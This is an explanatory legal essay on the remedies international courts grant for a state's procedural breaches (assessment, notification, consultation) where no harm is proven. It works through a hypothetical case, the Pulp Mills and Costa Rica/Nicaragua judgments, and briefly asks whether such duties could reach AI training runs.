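# Remedies for procedural breaches without proven harm, and whether procedural duties can restrain AI development

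## What international law can require after a procedural breach

International law places two kinds of duty on a state that permits a dangerous activity near its borders. Substantive duties concern the activity or its effects, such as a duty to keep emissions below a limit or to prevent serious harm abroad. Procedural duties require the state to take certain steps before or during the activity, such as studying the risks or notifying neighbouring states, regardless of how the activity turns out. If the state skips a step but nobody can prove that the activity caused harm, a court has to decide whether to order any remedy beyond a declaration that the state broke the law.

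Most of the law on that question comes from two texts that the International Law Commission, a body of lawyers elected by the UN General Assembly, finished in 2001. One covers the prevention of cross-border harm, and the other covers the consequences of breaking international law. Neither is a treaty, but courts and governments treat most of the text on consequences as a fair statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that states follow and accept as legally binding. It is less settled whether the text on prevention reflects customary law, at least in its details.

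### The duty to prevent harm, and the steps that go with it

The main substantive duty here is the harm-prevention rule, which requires a state to use all means at its disposal to prevent activities under its control from significantly harming other states. In an early application, the tribunal in the Trail Smelter arbitration between the United States and Canada required a Canadian smelter to stop damaging the State of Washington with its fumes. The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) (the Prevention Articles) build on the rule for hazardous activities that international law does not otherwise forbid. "Significant" harm in these articles is more than detectable but need not be serious. Either a high chance of significant harm or a low chance of disaster can trigger the duties.

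Under the rule, a state must exercise due diligence. This standard of care requires effort but does not require the state to guarantee a result, so the state is not answerable for every accident. More hazardous activities require more care. The standard also changes as knowledge improves, so a government has to keep up with the technology it regulates. After chemicals from a Sandoz plant polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not been diligent enough in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

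Three procedural duties accompany the rule. One requires the state to have an impact assessment, a study of the activity's likely harmful effects, before it authorises the activity. Under a European treaty on transboundary assessment, the study for a new crude oil refinery must describe reasonable alternatives, including not building it.

If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the state must notify the countries at risk and send them the technical information. The International Court of Justice, the UN court that hears disputes between states, recognized a duty to warn as early as 1949, in the Corfu Channel case. British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters. Albania knew, or must have known, about the mines and had warned nobody.

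Consultation follows if any of the states concerned asks for it. When France planned to divert water from Lake Lanoux, which fed a river flowing into Spain, an arbitral tribunal held that talks between the two governments had to be genuine, but it did not give Spain a veto.

The International Law Commission included a short standstill in this sequence, during which the state may not authorise the activity. Under Article 8, the state must wait up to six months for the neighbour's reply before it decides. Under Article 9, the two states then look for a solution that balances their interests. If they find none, the state planning the activity may go ahead, but it must take the neighbour's interests into account. According to the commentary, the neighbour would in effect hold a veto without that option. A neighbour that has not been notified can demand notification under Article 11, and during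 the talks that follow it can ask for the activity to be suspended "for a reasonable period", but only where appropriate.

How the procedural duties relate to the harm-prevention rule is not entirely clear. Brunnée's *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law* describes the common view among environmental lawyers that assessment and notification are part of due diligence and also separate duties that a state can breach on their own. On that view, a state that skips its assessment may also breach the harm-prevention rule, even if no harm results. Judges have disagreed about this, and the answer matters because a claimant who can prove only a procedural breach is in a much weaker position when the court decides on remedies.

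### Breach without damage

A state can commit an internationally wrongful act without causing harm. Article 2 of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), here the Responsibility Articles, requires only that conduct be attributable to the state and breach one of its international obligations. According to the commentary, whether a breach requires harm depends on the obligation. Its example is a treaty that requires states to enact a uniform law. A state that fails to enact the law breaches the treaty, and no other party has to show a loss.

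Duties to notify and consult work in much the same way. They also fall on the state itself, so a state that fails to notify or consult is in breach even if a private company will run the plant and the company's conduct is not attributable to the state.

Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, recounts the drafting of the Prevention Articles, which he led in its last years. In the early 1980s the first rapporteur on the subject, Robert Quentin-Baxter, proposed a sentence saying that failure to take a required step would not in itself give any right of action. His successor, Julio Barbosa, proposed deleting that sentence but would still have allowed redress only if the failure led to harm. The 2001 text went further than either. The International Law Commission accepted in its commentary on Article 1 that a state which neglects its preventive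 duties may incur responsibility for that neglect, but added that the neglect does not imply that the activity itself is prohibited.

### One case taken through the remedies

Suppose a state called Upland plans a chemical factory on a river that flows into Lowland. Upland's assessment finds a risk of significant pollution downstream. Upland authorises the factory without notifying Lowland, which learns of it from a newspaper. The factory opens, and two years of sampling show no pollution. Lowland sues, and both states accept that the Prevention Articles describe their duties correctly. Upland has broken its duty to notify.

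Lowland would do best to seek cessation first, which means asking that a wrongful act still under way be stopped. Under Article 30 of the Responsibility Articles, it has to show that the breach continues and that the duty is still in force. New Zealand failed to show this in the Rainbow Warrior arbitration of 1990. France had agreed to keep two of its agents on a Pacific island for three years and had let them leave early, but the three years were over by the time of the award, so the duty was no longer in force.

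Upland will argue that its breach ended on the day it signed the permit. Lowland can fairly reply that under Article 29 a state that breaks a duty must still perform it, and that the Prevention Articles call for an exchange of information for as long as the factory runs. But even if Lowland wins this point, cessation only requires Upland to end its wrongful act, which was failing to notify and consult Lowland. Lowland would get its notice and consultations late, and perhaps a temporary suspension if it can show that one is appropriate. It can't get a permanent shutdown through cessation, because running the factory was never the breach. This is a real loss for Lowland, since cessation, unlike restitution, has no proportionality limit.

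Article 30 also provides for assurances and guarantees of non-repetition, "if circumstances so require". Lowland would need to show that restoring the earlier relationship would not protect it, for instance because Upland had skipped notification several times before. The International Law Commission called these measures rather exceptional, and one forgotten or suppressed notice is unlikely to justify them.

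Article 31 requires the responsible state to make full reparation for the injury caused by its wrongful act, including material and moral damage. To claim reparation, Lowland must therefore show that the breach caused it an injury. It can do so even if the river is clean. According to the commentary, breaking a promise to another state infringes that state's right to performance, and the injured state can seek some form of reparation without proving material harm. Actual damage still strongly affects the form and amount of reparation.

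Lowland most wants restitution, which would mean removing the factory. The classic standard comes from the Factory at Chorzów case of 1928, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's court, held that reparation should restore the situation that would in all probability have existed without the illegal act. If Upland had sent the notice, Lowland would have had up to six months to reply, and consultations would have followed. Upland could then have approved the factory over Lowland's objections, so the factory would probably still have been built.

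The commentary on Article 34 largely rules out another reading Lowland might try, that restitution means returning to the situation before the permit, when there was no factory. Article 35 does define restitution as restoring the situation that existed before the wrongful act. But where the broken duty was a procedural condition on the use of a state's powers, restitution should not give the injured state more than it would have had if the duty had been performed. The International Law Commission pointed to the LaGrand case of 2001, in which the United States had failed to tell detained Germans of their right to consular help. For future cases of that kind leading to severe sentences, the Court required review and reconsideration of the conviction, but not release.

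Demolition therefore fails on causation. Even if Lowland could prove causation, say with files from Upland showing that an objection would have moved the factory elsewhere, Article 35 requires that restitution not be materially impossible and not impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit of restitution instead of compensation. Demolishing a working factory is expensive, and with no pollution shown, the benefit to Lowland seems small.

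A narrower order would be easier to defend against both objections. A court could order Upland to reopen the permit, notify Lowland, consult in good faith and decide again. That would give Lowland roughly what it lost and no more. Nothing in the Responsibility Articles rules out such an order, but it matters a great deal whether courts are willing to make one.

Under Article 36, compensation covers financially assessable damage that restitution has not made good. Lowland must prove the loss, its amount and its causal link to the breach, and it cannot recover for damage that is too remote. Because there was no pollution, Lowland has no lost catch or spoiled harvest to claim for. It could try to recover what it spent on sampling the river, but it would probably have done the sampling with or without a notice, so the claim is worth little or nothing.

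This results from the facts, not from the procedural character of the duty. In Corfu Channel, the United Kingdom recovered the full amount of its claim because Albania had failed to warn of the mines, although the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. A state that fails to warn can owe a large sum if the claimant proves that the failure caused serious damage.

The remaining remedy is satisfaction, which Article 37 requires for any injury that restitution and compensation cannot make good. It may be an acknowledgement of the breach, an expression of regret or a formal apology, and in litigation it is often the court's declaration that the state broke the law. Lowland needs to show only the breach and the injury to its legal right. Satisfaction must not be out of proportion to the injury or humiliate the responsible state. In the Rainbow Warrior case, the tribunal found a moral, political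 and legal injury to New Zealand's dignity and treated its public condemnation of France as appropriate satisfaction. Lowland can expect a declaration too, but the factory would stay open.

These rules apply by default. States can agree on special consequences for breaking a particular rule, and Article 55 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility gives those consequences priority. Upland and Lowland could have signed a treaty under which a permit granted without notice has no effect. They did not, so the general rules apply.

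### Before judgment, and before any court at all

Lowland would have been in a stronger position if it had acted while the factory was still being built. The International Court of Justice can order interim measures, which bind the parties and protect the disputed rights while a case is pending. The Court must first find that it appears to have jurisdiction. The applicant must then show that the rights it claims are plausible, that they face a real risk of irreparable prejudice, and that the matter is urgent, meaning that the prejudice could occur before the final judgment. The measures it requests must also be linked to those rights.

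Lowland could easily show that its claim is plausible, since the duty to notify is hardly in doubt. Showing a risk of irreparable prejudice would be harder. Lowland would argue that consultation about a finished factory is worth very little. Upland would answer that it builds at its own risk, and that the Court can always order changes or removal later. But if the Court accepts this answer, it may find years later that removal has become disproportionate because the factory is running, so the delay favours a state that builds quickly.

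None of this can happen unless Upland has consented to the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. A state can consent for a single dispute, in a treaty clause covering disputes about that treaty, or by a general declaration under Article 36 of the Court's Statute. Argentina, for instance, relied on a clause in a 1975 river treaty to bring *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010). Without Upland's consent, Lowland can use diplomacy and may be able to take countermeasures, which means withholding something it owes Upland to press it to comply.

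People ask the same question about AI because customary law does not limit what a developer may build, but its duties to assess and notify can apply to any activity that risks significant harm abroad. The International Law Commission declined to list the hazardous activities it had in mind, partly because new technology would soon make the list outdated. A state could therefore try to extend these duties to a training run, the weeks or months of computation that create an AI model, more easily than it could extend other customary duties. They would not automatically apply, since the Prevention Articles cover only harm that arises through an activity's physical consequences, and a training run fits that description less easily than a chemical factory does.

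## The Pulp Mills judgment of 2010

Argentina brought a claim much like Lowland's against Uruguay in 2006. Uruguay had approved a pulp mill on the river between the two countries before sending Argentina the impact assessment. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that Uruguay had broken its procedural duties. The court found no proof that the mill polluted the river and ordered nothing beyond a declaration, so the mill stayed open.

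### Two mills and a treaty procedure

The two countries manage the river under a 1975 treaty, the Statute of the River Uruguay, and through a joint commission, CARU. A state that plans works liable to affect the river's waters must first inform CARU, which has 30 days to decide whether the plan might cause significant damage to the other state. If CARU finds that it might, or cannot decide, the planning state must notify the other state and supply the technical data. The other state then has 180 days to reply, which CARU can extend. If it objects, it must give technical reasons and suggest changes, and the two states then have another 180 days to negotiate. If they still disagree, either can take the dispute to the Court.

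Two companies wanted to build pulp mills near Fray Bentos, on the Uruguayan bank. Uruguay authorised the first, planned by the Spanish company ENCE, on 9 October 2003 and sent Argentina the assessment later that month. The Finnish company Botnia applied for a permit for the second mill, Orion, on 31 March 2004. CARU asked Uruguay for more information about Orion that November. Uruguay sent none and authorised the mill on 14 February 2005. Argentina received the Orion file in instalments between August 2005 and January 2006.

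By then the two governments were negotiating. In May 2005 they had set up a group of technical experts with 180 days to resolve the dispute, and the group met twelve times. Meanwhile, Uruguay authorised Botnia to build a port, a chimney and the mill's concrete foundations. Uruguay declared the talks a failure on 31 January 2006, and Argentina did the same on 3 February. In March Uruguay's president asked both companies to suspend construction. Botnia stopped for ten days and ENCE for 90. In September ENCE announced that it would not build on its riverside site.

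### The refusal to stop construction

Argentina filed its case on 4 May 2006 and asked for interim measures the same day. It wanted Uruguay to suspend all authorisations for the two mills and stop building work at Orion until the final judgment (International Court of Justice, 2007).

On 13 July, the International Court of Justice (2006) refused Argentina's request for provisional measures by 14 votes to 1, because nothing in the record showed that the authorisations themselves posed an imminent threat of irreparable damage to the river. The Court explained in its press release (International Court of Justice, 2006) that Argentina had not shown that the mills' effluent would cause irreparable damage either, and that neither mill was due to open before August 2007. Inter Press Service reported that the Court also refused Argentina's request for an order that Uruguay cooperate in good faith,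 but left Argentina free to make a new request based on new facts.

The Court also warned that Uruguay, by carrying on with the work, "necessarily bears all risks relating to any finding on the merits", and that construction at the site could not create a fait accompli. Argentina could reasonably take this to mean that Uruguay might still have to dismantle a finished mill.

The Orion mill opened on 9 November 2007 and had been running for nearly two and a half years when the Court gave judgment on 20 April 2010.

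### Late notice, and a standstill that ended

The International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties under the treaty, and that declaring the breach was appropriate satisfaction. The one vote against came from Santiago Torres Bernárdez, whom Uruguay had appointed for this case, as a state may do when none of the judges has its nationality.

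The Court rejected several excuses from Uruguay. The mill companies had told CARU about their plans, but the duty to inform lay on the state. Uruguay had followed its own environmental legislation, but a state can't use domestic law to excuse the breach of a treaty. Uruguay also argued that the 2005 talks had made up for any earlier irregularity. The Court found that Argentina had not given up its procedural rights by agreeing to talk.

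Uruguay accepted that a state must not build while it negotiates, but claimed an exception for preparatory work, including the foundations. The Court allowed no exception, since foundations are part of a mill. It also held that a state may not authorise the project until the procedure is complete. The treaty did not state this standstill in full. The Court inferred it from the treaty's purpose, from the duty to perform treaties in good faith, and from a provision that lets the planning state go ahead if its neighbour raises no objection. It observed that the negotiations would otherwise have no purpose.

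Argentina argued that Uruguay had to wait for the Court's decision before building, because the treaty refers disputes that negotiations fail to settle to the Court. The Court disagreed. It had jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty's meaning and application, but the two states had not authorized it to decide whether a mill should go ahead. Once negotiations failed, the planning state could build "at its own risk". Uruguay's wrongful conduct therefore ended on 3 February 2006.

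Much of the remedy depended on when the breach ended. On Argentina's reading, Uruguay would have been in breach for another four years, while it finished the mill and put it into operation, and Argentina would have had a strong claim to cessation. On the Court's reading, the mill never operated in breach of the procedure.

### A clean river and a separate duty

Argentina also argued that the treaty's procedural and substantive duties were indivisible, so that a breach of the procedure was automatically a breach of the duty to protect the river. If that were right, Argentina could challenge the mill itself without proving pollution.

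The International Court of Justice accepted only part of this. It found a "functional link, in regard to prevention" between the procedural and substantive duties. The treaty states its substantive duties broadly, and its narrower procedural duties help the two countries fulfil them by keeping the countries in consultation. But a state answers for each kind of duty separately. It can give notice on time and still fail to protect the river, and it must answer for a missing notice even if the river stays clean. The Court added that a state might skip the procedure and then abandon its project, which would break the link. The Court returned to this separation in its 2025 climate opinion.

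The judgment does link procedure to substance in its treatment of impact assessments. The Court held that general international law now requires an assessment where a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, though it left each state to decide what the assessment must contain. It added that a state which made no assessment would not have exercised due diligence, the standard for the substantive duty to prevent pollution. Uruguay had required an assessment but shared it too late and through the wrong channel. *Pulp Mills* is therefore weaker authority on a state that never studies the risk than on one that studies it and keeps the results from its neighbour.

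Argentina lost its pollution claims by eleven votes to three. It had to prove its allegations, and the Court did not accept that a precautionary approach reversed the burden of proof. Some of Argentina's evidence was weak. Its dioxin claim, for instance, relied on a single fish with elevated levels, from a species that migrates widely. The Court also found no clear evidence that the mill was the source of other chemicals in the river. It concluded that there was "no conclusive evidence" that the mill had harmed the river or that Uruguay had failed to exercise due diligence.

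### Why the mill stayed open

Argentina asked the Court to have the situation before the breach restored "on the ground and in legal terms", which meant dismantling Orion. It also wanted compensation for losses in tourism and agriculture, an immediate end to the wrongful conduct, and guarantees that Uruguay would not bypass the procedure again. Uruguay replied that demolition would cost the country jobs and revenue, and that for a merely procedural breach a declaration would be adequate satisfaction. The Court agreed with Uruguay about the declaration. Its reasoning on the mill comes to this:

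1. Restitution, like any form of reparation, must be appropriate to the injury, taking into account the nature of the wrongful act.
2. The procedural duties did not prevent Uruguay from building the mill without Argentina's consent once the period for negotiation was over.
3. On the evidence, the operation of the mill had broken no substantive duty.
4. The presence of a working mill at Fray Bentos was therefore not itself unlawful. (The Court did not state this step, but the argument needs it.)
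5. Dismantling the mill is therefore not an appropriate remedy for the procedural breaches, and Uruguay owes no compensation for the losses Argentina claimed.

The Court did not consider the cost of demolition in this argument. It recalled the proportionality limit on restitution but never compared the value of the mill with the value of what Argentina had lost. On its reasoning, a cheap or half-built mill would also have survived. The judgment therefore protects any project that the state could lawfully have approved in the end, as long as nobody proves that the project causes unlawful harm.

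The Court denied compensation in one sentence, "for the same reasons". That should not be a general rule, because Corfu Channel had already established that a state can owe compensation just for failing to give a warning. The test should be whether the failure to notify caused the loss. Argentina would probably have failed that test too, since it had not shown that the mill damaged the river, but another claimant might be able to prove that an earlier warning would have saved it money.

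The Court refused to order cessation because the breaches had already ended. It refused to order guarantees of non-repetition because it presumes that a state will act in good faith after a court has found its conduct wrongful, and it saw no special circumstances that justified ordering them.

The Court did not separately address the narrower order that Lowland might have sought, an order to reopen the permit. Argentina's request to restore the situation "in legal terms" could have covered this. Perhaps the Court thought there was nothing to reopen, because it treated the 2005 talks as the negotiation the treaty required, and those talks had failed.

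None of the fourteen judges voted for demolition. All of them, including those who criticised the remedy, voted to reject the remaining claims. The Court denied restitution again in the Costa Rica and Nicaragua cases of 2015, where it also found procedural breaches without proof of significant harm.

### What proper consultation might have changed

The argument for keeping the mill open, like the argument against demolishing Upland's factory, assumes that proper consultation would have led to the same mill on the same site. If consultation might have led to a different mill, Argentina lost something more substantial than formalities.

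The strongest objection on this point comes from the *Joint Dissenting Opinion of Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma*. The judges argue that the substantive rules on shared rivers are so general that whether a state followed the procedure is often the best indication of whether it respected the substance. They think Uruguay might have chosen a more suitable site if it had followed the steps in the treaty. Because it did not, they argue, Argentina faced what was "obviously no different from a fait accompli". The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Vinuesa*, by the judge Argentina had appointed, adds that Argentina and CARU never had the chance to examine beforehand whether the river at Fray Bentos could dilute the mill's discharges.

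The Court's own explanation of the duty to notify supports them. The Court said that the neighbour needs full information so that the two states can, if necessary, negotiate changes to avoid damage. It would be odd to give the duty this purpose and then assume that performing it would have changed nothing.

The Court rejected Argentina's claim that nobody had considered alternative sites. It relied on a study for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank affiliate that helped to finance Orion. According to the study, Botnia compared four sites in 2003 and rejected one because fresh water was limited and birds used the area, another because it was close to residential, recreational and cultural areas, and a third partly because the river ran too low in the dry season. Vinuesa found this unconvincing because the study dated from September 2006, more than a year and a half after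 the permit, and covered the other sites in a single page. Nor had anyone claimed to have made an impact assessment for any of those sites.

Argentina could have gained something from consultation even if the mill had stayed where it was. It argued in Court that the mill should have had a third stage of effluent treatment to remove more phosphorus. Uruguay answered that this was feasible but would do more harm than good overall, because it would use so much more energy. The two governments could have settled that disagreement while the mill was still being planned, but by the time the Court heard the argument, the mill had been operating for almost two years.

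The failed talks of 2005 are the best evidence that the governments would never have agreed, but they show little about what earlier talks would have achieved, because Botnia was already at work on the site. The Court had held that negotiating under such conditions defeats the purpose, yet it also held that Uruguay could build from the date those talks failed. Vinuesa objected that this rewards a state for negotiating in bad faith, since the state may resume construction as soon as the talks collapse.

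Argentina's main loss was probably the chance to argue about the mill before anyone had spent money on it, rather than the delay itself. If Uruguay had gone to CARU on the day Botnia applied and every stage had run to its full length, the procedure would have taken 390 days and ended in late April 2005, about ten weeks after Uruguay actually issued the permit. The real process might have been slower, because CARU could extend the period for a reply, which did not begin until the neighbour had a complete file. But a standstill of this kind would have delayed a determined government by little more than a year.

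Uruguay would probably have built some version of the mill at Fray Bentos even if it had consulted Argentina properly, so the Court's refusal to order its demolition is defensible. The Court's reasoning is less convincing where it treats a declaration as a sufficient remedy for the lost consultation. Argentina had lost a chance of a better site or a cleaner design, and the Court never tried to estimate that chance.

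### The risk that Uruguay took

Argentina had anticipated the objection that demolition would be disproportionate. During the 2006 proceedings, Uruguay had said that continuing to build was its own choice and that it so accepted the risk of having to dismantle the mill. Argentina argued that a state that knowingly takes that risk cannot later complain about the expense. It also argued that a court should measure the burden of demolition at the start of the case, because from then on Uruguay knew that Argentina wanted the work stopped and the site restored. Uruguay wanted it measured at the date of judgment.

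This is a good argument, but the Court never answered it. The Court found demolition inappropriate for a procedural breach regardless of its cost, so it did not need to choose between the dates.

Uruguay had most plausibly risked a finding of pollution. If Argentina had proved that Orion was polluting the river, Uruguay could not have defended the mill by pointing out that it was already built, and the Court could have considered closure, expensive new equipment or compensation. So the warning of 2006 had some content. But a state that had notified its neighbour on time, negotiated in good faith and failed to agree would also have built at its own risk and faced the same orders if its mill polluted the river, so the only added consequence of skipping the procedure was the Court's declaration of breach.

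The Court therefore gave Argentina's right to be consulted little protection at either stage. In 2006 it let construction continue on the basis that a finished mill would not settle the dispute, and in 2010 it held that the failure to consult Argentina did not justify removing the mill.

Vinuesa would have held Uruguay to the standstill until the judgment. As a fallback, he suggested that even if Uruguay could build on its own territory at its own risk, it should not have been free to start using a shared river while the dispute was pending. Under that rule, Uruguay could have finished the mill in 2007 but not operated it until April 2010, which would have given Botnia and its lenders a reason to care whether Argentina received its notice. The Court found no basis in the treaty for extending the ban on construction, and a separate ban on operation would have faced the same difficulty.

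### How the missing procedure affected the evidence

The Court found no substantive breach by Uruguay because the evidence did not prove one, and Al-Khasawneh and Simma thought that the Court had handled the evidence wrongly. Both governments had presented scientists as members of their legal teams, so nobody could cross-examine them. The Court said that it would have preferred expert witnesses. The two judges replied that it could have appointed its own experts, as it did in Corfu Channel, when it sent three naval experts to evaluate visibility off the Albanian coast. World Trade Organization panels usually consult three to six experts in scientific disputes.

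They concluded that neither they nor the Court could tell whether the mill had polluted the river, because judges without expert help are not equipped to trace phosphorus through a river or choose between rival models of its currents. They voted against the finding in Uruguay's favour for that reason.

Vinuesa connected the weak evidence to the procedural breach. Argentina could take samples only on its own side of the river and had no access to the mill. Uruguay had broken duties to supply information, among others, so he thought it should have had to produce what was missing. The Court considered that Argentina was at no disadvantage, since it had gathered a great deal of data itself and Uruguay's material was available.

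The dispute over phenolic substances, a group of pollutants, suggests how earlier cooperation might have helped. Concentrations in the river sometimes exceeded CARU's limit. Argentina said this had begun with the mill, and Uruguay said it had been happening for years. The Court found too little evidence to attribute the high concentrations to the Orion mill. If both governments had agreed on a set of measurements before construction, those measurements might have settled the point, perhaps in Uruguay's favour.

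This point has limited weight, because most of the argument concerned discharges after 2007, and no notice in 2004 could have included measurements of those. But the rule on remedies still gives a state a reason to disclose little, because a neighbour with less information finds it harder to prove harm, and without that proof the neighbour can expect only a declaration.

### Objections to a bare declaration

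Judges Al-Khasawneh and Simma criticised the remedy, complaining that on the majority's approach a procedural breach "would not matter very much" unless someone could also prove a substantive one. They thought the link between the two kinds of duty should have influenced the choice of remedy, but they did not say which remedy they would have ordered, and they voted for the paragraph that called the declaration appropriate.

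Vinuesa regarded Uruguay's refusal to use CARU as a breach of the treaty's basic purpose. He therefore considered it a substantive breach, which the Court could not in principle repair merely by recognizing it. He also thought the Court had overlooked good reasons to demand a guarantee of non-repetition. Uruguay had bypassed the procedure twice, once for each mill, and was considering proposals for more. In November 2003 its foreign minister had told the Senate that referring the ENCE project to CARU would mean renouncing powers, which the government did not intend to do. Given this record, the presumption of good faith seems generous.

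He nevertheless accepted the declaration. The judgment obliges Uruguay to keep cooperating through CARU, which he thought made a separate guarantee redundant. This obligation is a weaker protection than he suggests, because Uruguay already owed that cooperation under the treaty and had avoided it twice.

### The mill and the river afterwards

In December 2009, four months before the judgment, Botnia transferred its stake in Orion to another Finnish company, UPM. The mill kept operating under its new owner.

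The Court did set out some duties for the future. Uruguay had to keep monitoring the plant and make sure its operator complied with Uruguayan law and CARU's standards. Both countries had to let CARU check water quality and assess the mill's effects. Later in 2010 the two governments agreed to monitor the river jointly through a scientific committee within CARU. Argentina thus obtained some of the shared oversight it had wanted, though it had never had a proper opportunity to change the mill itself.

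## The Costa Rica and Nicaragua judgments of 2015 and 2018

In *Pulp Mills*, Uruguay had required an impact assessment but shared it too late. Costa Rica made no assessment before it began building a road beside a Nicaraguan river in December 2010. Nicaragua had just dug a canal on Costa Rican land near the mouth of the same river. The International Court of Justice decided the two disputes together in *Construction of a Road in Costa Rica along the San Juan River* (2015). Nicaragua obtained a declaration that Costa Rica had breached a procedural duty. The Court also found that Nicaragua had breached its substantive duty to respect Costa Rica's territory, and in 2018 ordered it to pay US$378,890.59.

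The comparison involves the same Court, the same two countries and the same river, so it is about as close as any in international law. It is imperfect because Nicaragua had also sent in soldiers, which any court would treat more seriously than a missing study.

### A road without an assessment

An 1858 treaty gives Nicaragua the waters of the San Juan River. Costa Rica owns the right bank along the lower course and may use the river for trade. In October 2010 Nicaragua started dredging the river to make it easier to navigate, and dug a canal in a wetland of about three square kilometres that both countries claimed. Costa Rica sued in November and began building a road, Route 1856, a month later. Nicaragua brought its own case about the road in December 2011.

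The International Court of Justice first extended the duty it had recognised in Pulp Mills from industrial activities to any planned activity that may cause significant harm across a border. The state must find out whether such a risk exists and, if it does, carry out a full impact assessment before work starts. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult its neighbour where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

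At the hearings, Costa Rica's lawyers said that the government had made a preliminary assessment and found no significant risk. Such an assessment could have satisfied the first step, but Costa Rica produced no evidence of it. The Court therefore considered the risk itself, based on how the project would have looked at the end of 2010. The planned road was nearly 160 km long and followed the river for 108 km. About half of that stretch was within 100 metres of the water, and in places the road came within five metres. Builders would have to cut into slopes and clear forest in a region exposed to hurricanes and earthquakes, with two internationally protected wetlands nearby. The Court found a risk of significant harm, mainly from soil washing into the river.

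Costa Rica's main defense was that it faced an emergency. Nicaraguan troops had occupied the disputed wetland, and Costa Rica said it needed the road to reach police posts and remote villages and to evacuate the area if fighting broke out. It argued that its own law waived the assessment in an emergency and that international law deferred to domestic law on this point. Alternatively, it argued that international law had its own emergency exemption.

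The Court rejected the first argument because domestic law can help determine what an assessment contains, but not whether a state has to make one. It left the second argument undecided because Costa Rica had not shown an emergency that justified building at once. The road would take years to finish and served only part of the area that Costa Rica said it might have to evacuate. Costa Rica had shown no imminent threat of fighting in the districts the road crossed, and the dispute over the wetland was already before the Court. The government had declared the emergency in February 2011, after the work had begun. A state with a stronger claim to urgency could still make the second argument.

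Costa Rica also relied on three studies of the road, from 2012, 2013 and 2015. The Court held that they came too late. They described damage that the finished stretches had already caused and suggested repairs, but did not evaluate the risk of future harm. An assessment has to be done before construction so that it can influence the design. All the judges agreed that Costa Rica had breached its duty.

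### The notice that the Court did not examine

Nicaragua also complained that Costa Rica had not notified or consulted it. The International Court of Justice declined to rule on this under general international law. The Court explained in its press release that, without an assessment, it could not determine whether Costa Rica had to notify Nicaragua.

Costa Rica avoided a ruling on whether it should have notified Nicaragua because it had not assessed the road's impact, although the Court itself had just found that the road carried a risk of significant harm. The result is awkward because a court following this approach will find only one breach by a state that neither assesses nor notifies, the same number as for a state that makes a proper assessment, finds a risk and does not notify anyone.

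Judge Donoghue thought that the duty to notify could arise earlier (*Separate Opinion of Judge Donoghue*, 2015). Due diligence may require a state to contact its neighbour before or during the assessment, because the neighbour may hold information that the assessment needs. On the San Juan, for example, only Nicaragua could take samples from the river or allow Costa Rica to take them, so Costa Rica could hardly have assessed the effects on the water without asking Nicaragua. If the Court had adopted this reading, it could have examined Costa Rica's failure to notify Nicaragua even though Costa Rica had not done the assessment.

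### Two per cent of the sediment

To win more than a declaration, Nicaragua had to prove significant harm. Both countries accepted that soil from the road reached the river, but they disagreed about how much. Nicaragua's main expert estimated 190,000 to 250,000 tonnes a year. Costa Rica estimated about 75,000 tonnes, and said even this was too high because it ignored recent repairs.

The International Court of Justice compared these estimates with the river's total sediment load, without choosing between them. Costa Rica's expert put that load at about 12.7 million tonnes a year and Nicaragua's at about 13.7 million. Even on Nicaragua's figures, the road supplied at most 2 per cent of the total. The river's natural load varies greatly, so the Court would not infer significant harm from an addition of that size.

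Nicaragua argued that any harmful effect large enough to measure was significant. The Court disagreed, noting that the San Juan naturally carries a lot of sediment and that Nicaragua had not identified a level beyond which more sediment would do damage.

Nicaragua's more specific claims failed for lack of evidence:

- It said that the extra sediment forced it to dredge more, but it did not show that its dredging had increased. It had started dredging before the road existed.
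- It blamed the road for large deposits along the Costa Rican bank that obstructed boats. Satellite images showed that at least two of them were older than the road.
- It claimed harm to fish, but nobody had studied whether the species in the river were vulnerable to sediment.
- It relied on Costa Rica's own studies, which had found some local harm to water quality and small aquatic animals in streams that cross the road. The Court would not assume the same effect in a river nearly 300 metres wide.

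A Nicaraguan institute took the only measurements of the river itself, in 2011, when most of the road was still unbuilt, and in 2012, during construction. The measurements showed no significant effect.

The Court handled this evidence better than it had in Pulp Mills. It asked both governments to call their scientists as experts, and the lawyers and judges questioned them. It still refused to appoint its own expert, which Nicaragua had proposed in 2014, and decided not to visit the site.

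Nicaragua said that a sampling programme would not have helped, because nobody knew how much sediment the river had carried before the road was built. An assessment in 2010 might have recorded that level, so Costa Rica benefited from a gap in the evidence that its own breach had helped to create. But Nicaragua was partly responsible for the gap, because it controlled the river and, as Costa Rica pointed out, could have compared samples from above and below the construction works without knowing the earlier level. A better baseline would probably not have changed the result, since the 2 per cent figure was a ceiling based on Nicaragua's own estimates.

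### The remedies for the road

The International Court of Justice dealt with remedies for the road in five paragraphs. It held that a declaration was the appropriate satisfaction for the missing assessment, and it rejected Nicaragua's other requests.

The Court refused cessation because the failure to make an assessment "does not at present adversely affect the rights of Nicaragua" and was not likely to do so. In Pulp Mills, by contrast, the Court had found that the breach ended on a particular day. Costa Rica was still building the road in 2015 and had still not made a proper assessment. The Responsibility Articles do not require a claimant seeking cessation to show that the breach is currently harming it.

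The Court's result is easier to defend than the reason it gave. An assessment has to come before the work, so it was too late for Costa Rica to perform the duty for the stretches it had already built. The Court held that Costa Rica must make an assessment before any further works that carry a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica accepted this, but the Court put it in its reasoning and not in its formal orders.

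Nicaragua had asked for an order barring Costa Rica from any future development in the border area without an appropriate assessment. The Court answered that the duty applies only to risky activities and that it had no reason to expect Costa Rica to break the law again. The first point is an objection to the breadth of Nicaragua's request, which the Court could have met by limiting the order to road work that carried a risk. Without the order, Costa Rica would make the first judgment about whether the next stretch was risky, and it had already made that judgment badly once.

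The Court reasoned that restitution and compensation are remedies for material injury. Nicaragua had not proved significant harm or any other substantive breach, so neither restoring the land to its earlier condition nor compensation was appropriate. The Court cited Pulp Mills for this reasoning.

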